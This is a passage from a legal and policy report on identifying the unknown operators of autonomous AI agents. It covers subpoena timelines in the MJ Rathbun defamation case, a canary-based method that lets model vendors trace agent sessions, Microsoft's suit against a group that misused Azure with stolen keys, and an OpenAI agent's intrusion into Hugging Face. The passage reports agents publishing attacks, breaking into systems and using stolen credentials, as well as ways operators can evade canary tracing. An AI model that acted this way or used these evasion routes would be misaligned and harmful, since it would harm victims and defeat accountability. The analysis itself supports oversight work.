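A plaintiff may be able to avoid most of this dispute by asking the vendor to search its own logs for the published post and hand over only the subscriber records of the account that produced it. The Act restricts disclosure but doesn't stop a company from searching its own systems. The vendor could object that its answer would reveal what the account had written, but that objection is weak when the text is already on a public blog. It could also object to the burden of the search. Separately, the vendor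 may not be technically able to find the right session.

### A timeline for the MJ Rathbun case

The table below is for a case in which someone in Shambaugh's position hires a lawyer immediately and a California court accepts the case, so nobody has to reissue the subpoenas. It allows 14 days to prepare the complaint, 21 days for the judge to permit the first subpoena, and 14 days for permission in each later round. The 21 days is plausible because Strike 3 waited from March to April for permission in its case against the AT&T subscriber, but a busy court could take much longer.

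The time for service and objections comes from a 2021 order in *Coalition Development Limited v. Google LLC*. The judge gave the company seeking the records five days to serve Google, Google five days to notify the account holders, and the account holders 14 days to object. GitHub's two weeks fit within those 24 days. The table assumes that each company answers as soon as that period ends and that nobody objects.

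| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 February | The agent publishes the attack |
| 14 | 25 February | The plaintiff files the complaint and asks to subpoena GitHub |
| 30 | 13 March | The standard retention period ends for prompts sent on the day of the attack |
| 35 | 18 March | The judge permits the first subpoena |
| 40 | 23 March | GitHub receives it |
| 59 | 11 April | GitHub releases an email address and several IP addresses |
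| 78 | 30 April | Google, the server host and the model vendors receive subpoenas |
| 97 | 19 May | They release their subscriber records |
| 116 | 7 June | The payment company and the internet provider receive subpoenas |
| 135 | 26 June | They release a name and address |

The search takes about four and a half months, which leaves more than seven months before a one-year limitation period for defamation ends. Most of the subscriber records should still exist by then, but the main risk is that the internet provider will have deleted its address records. If it keeps them for 180 days, as Comcast has done, the last subpoena arrives 64 days before they are deleted. A ten-week dispute over any of the earlier subpoenas would make it arrive too late.

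The prompt logs would be gone by the time the model vendors receive their subpoenas on day 78, which is 48 days after the standard retention period for the attack's logs has ended. Including the vendors in the first round would not help, because those subpoenas would arrive on day 40, after the period had ended even for prompts from the agent's last days, around 17 February. To reach the vendors in time on this schedule, the plaintiff would have had to file within four days of the attack, but the operator did not reveal that the agent used several vendors until about the sixth day.

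A vendor might still be able to name the operator without the logs. OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to prompts and responses, and it treats account and billing information separately. On day 78, OpenAI could still check whether the email address from GitHub belonged to a customer. But it might no longer be able to show that this customer's account had produced the post, which would matter if the operator denied it.

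### What a preservation letter would change

A preservation letter asks a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. It doesn't ask for disclosure, so a victim can send one on the first day, before filing a lawsuit. If every vendor honoured such a letter for 90 days, the prompt logs would survive until day 91 and still exist when the second round of subpoenas arrived on day 78.

Companies promise to preserve records for governments, but a private plaintiff may not get the same promise. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider must keep records for 90 days when a government agency asks, and the agency can renew the request once. GitHub offers 90 days to American law enforcement in criminal investigations. OpenAI offers government agencies 90 days and a 90-day extension, and warns that records may not survive without a request. Its page on civil subpoenas does not mention preservation.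 A company that is not a party to a lawsuit usually has no duty to keep records just because a private person asks.

A letter asking a company to keep its records may still work. OpenAI allows itself to keep logs longer when reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm, and a letter describing an agent's attack on a named person gives it a reason to do so. Anthropic can also keep data longer to enforce its rules. The letter also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know anyone needed the records.

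The larger problem at the start is telling the vendors what to preserve. Shambaugh did not know which vendor's model had written the post. GitHub could act on a preservation letter immediately because it could find the account by name, but a model vendor would have to search its logs for the post's text or preserve everything from the relevant hours.

A plaintiff who can file quickly should ask the judge for a preservation order along with the subpoena. A judge may grant the order more readily than early discovery, because it reveals nobody's identity and the harm from waiting is obvious. Victims of hacking or fraud can also report the crime and ask the police to send a preservation request. If they do this on day one, OpenAI's two periods would last until day 181, well beyond the end of the table. This would rarely help with defamation, because police in the United States seldom investigate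 it.

### Where the trail breaks

Some gaps in the records block only one way of identifying the operator. A proxy company that keeps no logs cannot match an IP address to a customer, but the operator's email and payment records may still identify them. A stolen API key leads to the victim's account, as in a case that Microsoft brought against a group of hackers. The vendor may still have the IP addresses from which the thief used the key, and the theft doesn't affect the platform's records.

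Deleting a rented server destroys what was on it, including the agent's files and its messages with the operator, but the host may still have the customer's billing and login records. Deletion therefore interferes more with proving fault than with identifying the operator.

Identifying the operator usually takes longer when the account is with a foreign company. The plaintiff may need help from a court in that country, and the other records may be deleted in the meantime. If the country's courts do not cooperate, the plaintiff cannot use that account to identify the operator. A prepaid card can also make the payment records useless for this purpose if nobody checked the buyer's identity.

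If the operator runs the language model on their own machine, no model vendor has logs or an account to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method for this reason. But the platform, email provider and internet provider that the agent uses keep the same records whichever model it runs on. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, the plaintiff would lose a useful source but could still reach the operator through the other records in the table.

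The search can therefore continue after any one of these breaks if another route remains open. It fails when every route ends before reaching a real person, or when the last company that could identify one has deleted its records. An operator planning a fraud has good reason to close every route, but one running a "social experiment" in their spare time has less reason to and may well have left a real name on at least one account.

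### Is tracing a "non-starter"?

In MIT Technology Review in March 2026, the legal scholar Noam Kolt described tracing agents to their owners as a non-starter. He is right if he means that victims have no ready way to look up an agent's owner. Nothing in MJ Rathbun's posts identified an account at a model vendor, and no public register connects agents to people.

Chocron and colleagues think investigators can already trace individual incidents, and call the problem one of "throughput, not feasibility". Each incident needs its own investigation across several companies, while one operator can run many agents at once. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025.

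They assert that individual tracing works without fully demonstrating it, and an investigator with police powers can get records that a civil plaintiff cannot. Their discussion of the Hugging Face intrusion also partly supports Kolt. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the traffic. The link emerged only after OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test and the two investigations connected. A victim would not have that help if the vendor noticed nothing.

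Still, "non-starter" is too strong for a case like Shambaugh's. GitHub has a published procedure for giving civil plaintiffs the email address and some of the IP addresses behind an account, and both can lead to companies that hold more information about the operator. Kolt's description is more accurate when the victim cannot pay for three rounds of subpoenas or waits several months before seeing a lawyer. The cost alone would stop many people harmed by a single blog post.

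## Can a model company find the right account from an agent's behaviour?

A model vendor can look up a customer by email address, but a victim may know only what the agent did and when. Even a willing vendor has no obvious way to tell which sessions belong to the agent in the complaint, because its logs link model calls to accounts but don't show what the agent did with the model's answers. Chocron and colleagues use the term "agent attribution" for linking an agent's observed behaviour to the account or person responsible for it. They propose a method for doing this and test it in experiments.

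### How a canary search works

Their method relies on a canary, a distinctive signal that someone places in what an agent will read, so that a vendor can later find it in its logs. The search has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, works out what the agent reads and places a canary there. If the agent answers messages, the investigators can simply write to it. If it doesn't, they have to predict where it will go next and leave the canary there, for example in a file on a server it is likely to search.
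2. The investigators record when the agent read the canary. They send the canary and a short time window around that moment to each vendor that takes part.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window. A session is one continuous piece of work, such as a conversation or an attempt to break into a website.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and its staff review the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend a customer, or give the results to the investigators.

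The MJ Rathbun agent would have been easy to reach, because its operator had told it to look for mentions of itself and respond. A GitHub comment addressed to it would probably have ended up in a prompt. The operator switched between vendors, but investigators could have sent the same search request to all of them. They would have had to act within about six days, while the agent was still running.

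Chocron and colleagues argue that investigators have to supply the signal, because the vendor needs something in the session that an outsider can describe. This overlooks the text the agent has published, which may also be in the vendor's log because logs can include the model's answers. Their definition of a canary also covers any long passage that the agent has read and that is unique within the window, so Shambaugh's comment closing the request might have worked as one without anyone planning it.

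Planting a canary is more useful when the agent leaves little text behind, as in a break-in, or when the vendor has already deleted its logs of the original harm. A plaintiff who gets a judge's permission five weeks after an attack, when the 30-day retention period has passed, can still plant a canary and give the vendor new logs to search, but only if the agent is still active.

### Exact text and meaning

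The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a support agent. The vendor finds it with an ordinary text search. Another session is very unlikely to contain a long, random code by coincidence, but other people or agents may have read the code if it was on a public page.

In the experiments, the search found every code planted in a conversation or in a website's responses to a hacking agent. Codes on ordinary web pages did not always reach the model, because agents often strip or summarise a page first. Chocron and colleagues report visible codes that still got through more than 60% of the time when a language model had extracted the page's content. Exact codes are less reliable with voice agents, which may mishear them, and an operator trying to hide can filter them out.

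For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use canaries of meaning. These are traits such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a web page, which usually survive rewording. The vendor detects them with a classifier, a program trained to recognise each trait.

A single trait, such as anger, can't identify a caller because many callers share it. The investigators therefore secretly draw *k* traits from a longer list and plant all of them, and the vendor reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of them. The list for conversations had 30 traits, which allows 142,506 different sets of five.

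Suppose each trait appears in one ordinary conversation in ten, independently of the others. About 0.9% of ordinary conversations would then contain at least three of the five by chance, and about 0.05% at least four. Raising *m* therefore protects innocent customers, but it also makes the vendor more likely to miss the agent, because the vendor's classifier sometimes fails to detect a planted trait.

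### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries of meaning in three settings. For conversations, they had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges on everyday topics. For web browsing, they planted traits in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking, they built an agent that tried to solve fifteen practice challenges by breaking into websites made for the purpose. They varied the number of planted traits, and the results in this table are for five.

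| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The results depend heavily on *m*. Requiring all five traits on web pages reduced false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but it also lowered the detection rate for marked pages to 86.3%.

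These results are promising, but they come from easier conditions than a vendor would face. The conversations were synthetic and of one general kind, while a vendor's logs also contain material such as code, translations and legal drafts. The hacking figure is based on so few unmarked sessions that one more false match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have given the classifier more chances to find the traits.

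Operators who understand the method can also partly evade it. In one test, informed evasion lowered recovery to 19% for conversations at the setting in the table. In other tests, evasion made the agent less useful, which would be a drawback for a fraudster. A hobbyist who isn't expecting a search is unlikely to try it.

### How many innocent customers would match?

A vendor may have to search a great many sessions to find one agent. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window and one of them was the agent's, the 1.5% false-match rate for the conversation setting in the table would produce about 150 innocent matches. The agent's session would probably match too, but any one match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

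Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter setting for conversations, which uses nine planted traits and requires six for a match. This setting finds 79% of marked sessions and wrongly matches 0.2% of unmarked ones. The investigators can then repeat the search with a new set of traits and keep only the accounts that match both times.

| Search of 10,000 sessions | Innocent matches expected | Chance of finding the agent | Share of expected matches that are correct |
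|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 3 of 5 traits | 150 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| One round, 6 of 9 traits | 20 | 79% | 4% |
| Two rounds, 6 of 9 traits | 0.04 | 62% | 94% |

The second round makes the search much more convincing, but the search then misses the agent 38% of the time. The number of innocent matches also depends on how many sessions the vendor has to search. With a million sessions in the window, two rounds would leave about four innocent matches. A third round would reduce that to 0.008 on average, but the agent would match in all three rounds only 49% of the time.

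The 94% also applies only if the agent uses this vendor. If investigators have to ask five vendors with 10,000 sessions each, the expected number of innocent matches rises to 0.2, and the share of matches that are correct falls to about three in four. If the operator runs the language model on their own computer, every match is wrong. An operator who changes vendors between the two rounds, as MJ Rathbun's might have done, would also be missing from the results.

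A more serious problem is that the two rounds' errors may not be independent. Ordinary sessions in the hacking test triggered an average of 6.3 of the classifier's 28 trait detectors. Sessions that trigger many more will tend to match whichever traits the investigators draw. A company whose support agent talks to angry customers all day could match in round after round.

Large customers are also more likely to be matched by mistake because they have more sessions. At the stricter setting, a customer with 100 sessions in the window has about an 18% chance of at least one match, and about a 3% chance of matching in both rounds, even if all the errors are independent. The 0.04 in the table is calculated as if each session came from a separate customer, so it understates how often a busy account would come under suspicion.

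### Can a subpoena make a vendor search its logs?

The protocol relies on a body that already has a trusted relationship with the vendor. The vendor checks that each request comes from that body, records it for later audit and keeps it secret from the operator. A private plaintiff has no such relationship and would need a Rule 45 subpoena. Court papers are normally public, so the plaintiff might also need the judge's permission to file the request under seal. Otherwise, the operator could learn about the canary before the agent encounters it.

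Planting the canary in a public comment doesn't require a court order, but making the vendor search for it does. The vendor would probably object first that the search is an undue burden. Under Rule 45, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a judge who orders a nonparty to comply must also protect it from significant expense. The practice guide *Nonparty discovery* adds that a subpoena cannot make a nonparty create new documents.

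A vendor could argue that a list of matching accounts is a new document. Google made a similar argument in *Gonzales v. Google, Inc* (2006), in the federal court in northern California. The US government wanted web addresses and users' search queries for a study of filtering software, and Google said extracting them would require new code and up to eight days of engineering time. Judge James Ware still ordered it to produce 50,000 web addresses. Google had not claimed it couldn't extract them, the request was small, and the government had agreed to pay.

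That reasoning helps a plaintiff who offers to pay a vendor to search a few minutes of logs for an exact code. It helps less with canaries of meaning, because the vendor would have to run a classifier over every session in the window, and perhaps train one first. That is closer to commissioning a study than to retrieving a record. Vendors already use similar classifiers to detect misuse, so the burden may shrink, but few judges would order a company to build one for someone else's defamation case.

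OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it cannot search by content at all. In the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, it offered to search a sample of ChatGPT logs for conversations involving their work. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the judges rejected that offer and ordered it to produce all 20 million logs in the sample. But OpenAI was the defendant in that case, and courts generally expect more of a party than of an outsider.

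Homeland Security investigators have already had OpenAI look for an account this way. The administrator of several child-abuse websites told an undercover agent about things he had typed into ChatGPT and what it had answered. The investigators then obtained a warrant for the account behind those exchanges. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet of data. She considers a false match highly unlikely because the warrant specified long and distinctive responses. The case shows little about how useful the search was, since Red Hot Cyber's *What you write on ChatGPT is evidence* (2025) reports that the investigators identified their suspect from details he had given them.

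### The privacy objection

Ware refused to make Google hand over even 5,000 search queries with no names attached. They would have added little to the study, and he thought disclosing them could cause Google to lose its users' trust. He also worried about the users' privacy, because people type their own names and card numbers into search engines, but he did not need to rule on that.

An order by Grewal (2013), in *Optiver Australia Pty Ltd. & Anor. v. Tibra Trading Pty Ltd*, is a bigger obstacle for a private plaintiff. Optiver, a trading firm, accused former employees of using its source code to start a rival, and suspected them of deleting the emails that would prove it. It asked Google for the senders, recipients and dates of emails in certain accounts that contained "Optiver" or "PGP", an encryption system. Grewal, a magistrate judge in northern California, rejected the request because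 any answer would reveal that the emails contained those words, and the Stored Communications Act protects content "no matter how insignificant".

A vendor that names the account whose prompt contained a canary would likewise reveal part of that prompt. Optiver already knew its own search terms and wanted to learn who had used them. A canary search reveals the same thing, which weakens the reply a plaintiff could make, that they wrote the canary and would learn no new words from the answer. The same reasoning would apply to a search for the agent's published post, so the vendor's objection is stronger than it might seem given that the post is public.

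The plaintiff has a better argument if the Act does not protect prompts at all, but whether it does is unsettled. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Pfefferkorn argues that it does. She points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as communications, and the words people type into search engines as content. Grewal's order does not bind other judges, but if they follow it and agree with Pfefferkorn about prompts, a civil subpoena cannot compel a canary search. Police can avoid this problem by getting a warrant.

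Grewal did let Optiver have the senders, recipients and dates of emails between particular addresses, because Google could select those without looking at the text. A plaintiff might similarly ask a vendor to match times instead of words. MJ Rathbun left 59 hours of public activity on GitHub, and a vendor could look for accounts that called its model shortly before each action. Accounts that run constantly would also match, so this would probably only narrow the list of candidates.

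Privacy advocates also object to searching everyone's records to find one person. EFF urges AI companies to resist such "reverse" demands. Pfefferkorn warns that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered the same prompt. She compares this to the warrants police have used to make Google identify phones near a crime scene. The majority in *Chatrie v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) noted that Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google later moved the location data onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Vendors that receive many canary requests could similarly decide to keep fewer logs.

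The Court held in *Chatrie* that obtaining this location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left open whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so the ruling doesn't directly limit a private plaintiff.

### When should a match justify naming a customer?

Courts let Strike 3 identify internet subscribers who may be innocent, but the investigators have usually recorded the right connection, and the doubt is about who was using it. A canary match, however, may point to an account that has nothing to do with the agent. Chocron and colleagues recommend that the threshold for a match depend on the consequences of an error. A vendor might reasonably investigate 20 accounts itself, but a judge should not give a plaintiff 20 names when at least 19 belong to strangers.

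A single match on a long random code that only the agent could have read should be enough to justify disclosure. For canaries of meaning, a judge should at least require that the same account match in two rounds and that the vendor estimate the error rate from its own traffic. The vendor could estimate that rate by also searching for sets of traits that nobody planted. If the suspected account matches those sets too, its match with the planted set is very weak evidence.

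The judge could also order disclosure in stages, as happened in *Chatrie*. Google first gave the police location data without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people. A model vendor could first report only how many accounts matched. If one remained after the second round, the vendor could compare that account's logged answers with the agent's public posts, notify the customer and allow time for an objection before giving the plaintiff a name. A judge who agrees with Grewal might find that even the first report discloses too much, although a bare number seems unlikely to expose anyone's communications.

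## How have hidden operators been found so far?

Two companies attacked through AI systems found out who was responsible without planting a canary. Microsoft sued ten unknown people in December 2024 over the misuse of an image generator on its servers, and named four defendants ten weeks later, relying partly on court orders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and learned within a week, without a court order, that the agent was OpenAI's.

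### Microsoft's case against ten Does

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that broke its rules. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and made thousands of harmful images, some of them sexual images of celebrities.

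The group's users typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which sent it to a reverse proxy. The proxy forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key, through a connection run by Cloudflare, and saved a copy of the image on an Amazon server in Virginia. Azure's records would therefore have pointed to the customer who owned the key and to the proxy, but not to the person who typed the description. These people were misusing a model by hand rather than operating autonomous agents, but they were hidden in much the same way.

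Microsoft sued on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. It filed the complaint under seal, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft knew none of the ten defendants' names and identified them by the websites, stolen keys and GitHub tools they had used.

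The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website and redirect its traffic to the company's own investigators, a Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* identifies the website as aitism.net, a hub of the operation. Microsoft also obtained early discovery and could preserve evidence at the places that hosted the group's infrastructure. The case was still under seal when the judge authorised the seizure, so the group had no warning and less chance to delete evidence.

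### How members of the group informed on each other

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the court papers became public on Friday 10 January 2025. The next morning, one of Microsoft's lawyers, Robert Uriarte, received an email with the subject line "drago". The sender wrote that Drago was the person Microsoft was looking for and was using and selling access to Azure.

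Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reproduces emails, including one that described a website selling Azure keys and a proxy with more than 3,500 users. That email also listed several people, including someone called asakuri. On a discussion board, an anonymous user wrote that the member known as Fiz had leaked his first name, Arian, on two coding services. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with "arian" in its address. Members of the group also published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

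Microsoft suspected that several of the people who emailed its lawyers belonged to the group. Those senders had an obvious reason to blame others, so Microsoft would have needed other evidence before relying on what they wrote. Still, three of the four people it later named used aliases that appear in the emails.

### Who Microsoft identified

Microsoft submitted its amended complaint on 27 February 2025. The table shows what it alleged about each person.

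| Person | Where they appeared to live | Status in the amended complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz"), formerly Doe 1 | Iran | Named |
| Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") | Hong Kong | Named |
| Alan Krysiak ("Drago") | United Kingdom | Named |
| Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") | Vietnam | Named |
| Doe 2 | Illinois | Identified, but left unnamed and dropped from the case |
| Doe 3 ("Sekrit") | Austria | Unnamed |
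| Does 4 to 7 | Not given | Known only by aliases such as "dazz" and "jorge" |
| Does 8 to 10 | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Unnamed |

The table covers 13 people, although Microsoft originally sued ten. Three of the 13, Does 8 to 10, were "newly discovered" users who had broken into the service but did not seem to have made prohibited images with it. Because Microsoft found more people as it investigated, naming four defendants reduced the number of unknown ones by fewer than four.

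Microsoft had also identified a person in Florida. It withheld both Americans' names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reports that all six identified people were among the original ten Does, but the amended complaint links only Yadegarnia and the person in Illinois to the original Does.

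According to CyberScoop, Microsoft's original complaint listed at least three of the people who provided the tools as living outside the United States. If those were Does 1 to 3, Microsoft was wrong about one of them, who turned out to live in Illinois.

Knowing a defendant's name was also not enough to support every claim. Microsoft's hacking claim over access to Azure covers the other three named defendants but not Yuen, probably because the complaint describes his version of the proxy as a tool for reaching Google's cloud service.

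### What did "investigation and discovery" contribute?

Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" with what it learned about Does 1 to 3, but does not say what each contributed or which company's records, if any, led to which person. The phrase suggests that early discovery helped, but not that a subpoena produced any of the four names.

Cloudflare and Amazon, which the group used, would normally have records of who opened the accounts behind the proxy and the server. The seized website could have revealed the network addresses of people who kept trying to use it. Anyone could also have started from two public GitHub accounts. One, called notfiz, held the code for de3u, and the other, which had Yuen's alias as its name, held his version of the proxy.

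Microsoft says the lawsuit itself produced important information, because the seizure and the publicity made members talk. The dates of the emails support this. But Microsoft also wants its lawsuits to deter other groups, so it has a reason to emphasise how well this one worked. Its published evidence for Yadegarnia's identity includes a screenshot of a LinkedIn profile with no posts and no followers. The profile would be weak evidence on its own, since anyone can create one in any name. No court is known to have tested whether he is Fiz.

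Microsoft took 70 days after filing the case to name the four. That is within Rule 4(m)'s 90-day limit, which in any case does not apply to service in a foreign country. Microsoft had been investigating for almost five months before it sued.

### Jurisdiction over defendants abroad

The Virginia court also needed jurisdiction over the defendants, most of whom seemed to live abroad. Microsoft based its main argument on web addresses. The group distributed de3u through a page on rentry.org and used aitism.net as part of its proxy network. The registries that manage .org and .net addresses, the Public Interest Registry and Verisign, are both based in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft argued that every visit to the group's sites depended on the registries' services, and that people with the defendants' technical knowledge must have understood this. It also pointed to the Amazon server in Virginia where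 the proxy saved images.

If the argument about web addresses were sufficient, a plaintiff could sue in Virginia almost anyone in the world who has a .org or .net website. The argument is especially weak for rentry.org, a public service on which anyone can post a page, because the group had not registered that address itself. The server is a stronger connection to Virginia, since the defendants allegedly set up their software to send every image there.

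Microsoft's alternative argument, under Rule 4(k)(2), was much stronger than the one based on where two registries have their offices. The rule lets a federal court consider a foreign defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole when no single state's courts would have jurisdiction. The group had used servers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare, and had stolen keys from American companies.

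The rule applies only to claims under federal law. It could help someone hacked by an agent whose operator lives abroad, but not someone defamed by one. A plaintiff who knows nothing about where Doe lives may also struggle to argue that no state has jurisdiction over Doe.

The judge's early orders do not strongly support either argument, because no defendant could challenge Microsoft's theory while the case was under seal, and courts often examine jurisdiction more closely once someone disputes it.

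### Where the case stands

The outcome of the case is unclear. Law360 now lists it under Does 4 to 10, as in the amended complaint, which suggests that the court accepted the amendment and that Microsoft has not replaced those placeholders with real names. The only news coverage on Law360's page for the case dates from January 2025.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of the company's actions against hackers through June 2026, describes the seizure but mentions no judgment or arrest. It reports such results for other cases, including arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 and prison sentences in Egypt in February 2026, so Microsoft would probably have reported a similar success here. The lawsuit evidently disrupted the group and identified some of its members, but there is no sign that any of them has paid damages.

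### What Microsoft had that most victims lack

Microsoft was both a victim and the company running the model. Azure stores prompts and generated images for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and authorised employees can review material that its systems flag. Microsoft could therefore begin with its own records in July 2024, without asking a judge. Most victims would have to ask another company for such logs, perhaps after they had been deleted.

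Microsoft also had the resources for a long investigation. Its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the case, and its Digital Crimes Unit, which investigates hackers and fraudsters, has years of experience with similar lawsuits. The unit's later cases show how quickly an experienced plaintiff can get early discovery. In June 2026 Microsoft, again represented by Uriarte, sued five Does in Florida over two malicious programs that shared infrastructure. According to the court papers listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the company asked for early discovery on 10 June and received permission the next day. In its AT&T case, Strike 3 had to wait until the following month for permission.

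The group's size also helped to identify its members. They knew each other's aliases, traded tools and had reasons to quarrel, so a lawsuit against all of them encouraged some to inform on others. A person who runs one agent alone has no accomplices who could inform on them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face also had detailed records of what its attacker did, but they did not reveal who the attacker was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that broke into several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The company used other AI agents to analyse its attack log, and within hours it had a timeline and a list of the credentials the attacker had touched.

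Hugging Face could not tell which language model was behind the attack. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open one that the attacker ran without restrictions. The agent had worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and had controlled its attack through public web services. These methods make it difficult to trace an attack to a single source. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

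The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it did not yet suspect its own models. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted it to unusual activity in its research systems, but its staff did not at first connect the activity to Hugging Face.

They then found that OpenAI's agents had been storing files for their attacks in an account at an outside storage company. On 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

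The matching credentials were not conclusive, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could also have found them. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server. The three matches together are very hard to explain as a coincidence. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

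The companies' first public accounts did not fully agree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset as the way in. OpenAI's later report also describes malicious datasets, and gives a detailed sequence that includes the stolen credentials. So the early difference is not a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's models carried out the attack.

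### Why Hugging Face needed no subpoena

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and was willing to compare evidence, so Hugging Face didn't need a court to make it disclose anything. OpenAI both operated the agents and supplied their models, so its own records could connect the attack to the responsible organisation.

Cooperation was easier because OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face and both companies had security teams that could recognise each other's evidence. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. An operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason not to call the victim.

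OpenAI's discovery also depended on luck. The activity that triggered the alert of 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended about six days earlier. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to connect itself to the breach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that confirmation came roughly ten days after the intrusion. Several rounds of subpoenas would probably have taken much longer.

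### What subpoenas might have found

If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face could have sued a John Doe defendant for hacking and subpoenaed the companies whose services appeared in its logs. But many of the accounts would have led to innocent people. The storage account the agents used belonged to someone whose credentials were exposed online. The agents also relayed traffic through an application that someone else was running on the cloud service Modal, and they entered Hugging Face with its users' credentials.

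Account holders' names would therefore have been of little use, as the key owners' names were in Microsoft's case. Hugging Face would have needed the network addresses that had connected to those accounts and to the application on Modal, and the times of the connections. Those addresses might have led to OpenAI or its cloud providers, if somebody had kept the logs.

The hostname was probably the best clue, but OpenAI has not published it, so it is unclear whether an outsider could have recognised it. If it included a web domain registered to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have found the company through a public register and might not have needed a subpoena. If it was an internal label that meant nothing outside OpenAI, it would mainly have helped Hugging Face confirm a suspicion it already had. Hugging Face apparently did not make the connection until OpenAI called.

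### Has anyone sued the unknown operator of an autonomous agent?

None of these cases produced a Doe lawsuit over an autonomous agent. Microsoft sued unknown people, but they were using an image generator themselves. The nonprofit's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion concerned autonomous agents, but it could name OpenAI as the defendant because OpenAI had already accepted responsibility. Shambaugh was dealing with an autonomous agent whose operator was unknown, but he chose not to sue.

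It is uncertain whether anyone else had filed such a lawsuit by December 2026. A case can be secret at first, as Microsoft's was for about three weeks, and a complaint in a state court may go unnoticed. A plaintiff may also sue over a fraud or break-in without knowing that an agent carried it out, and the complaint would then look like one in an ordinary Doe lawsuit.

Companies whose systems an agent has broken into are the plaintiffs best placed to bring a Doe case. They have their own logs, can often pay for an investigation and usually do not have to pass an unmasking test.

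## What can an injunction do against a defendant with no name?

A company that an AI agent has broken into usually wants to identify the operator and stop the agent. Subpoenas help only with the first. For the second, the company can ask for an injunction, which federal judges have granted even against people who were still unidentified when the case closed. These orders have little direct effect on the unknown person and work mostly because other companies carry them out.

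### From a temporary order to a permanent one

The quickest option is a temporary restraining order. Rule 65, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lets a judge grant one without notice to the defendant. Sworn, specific facts must clearly show that the plaintiff will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the defendant can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also describe any efforts to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Jensen thought that was too short to be useful in the See's candy case.

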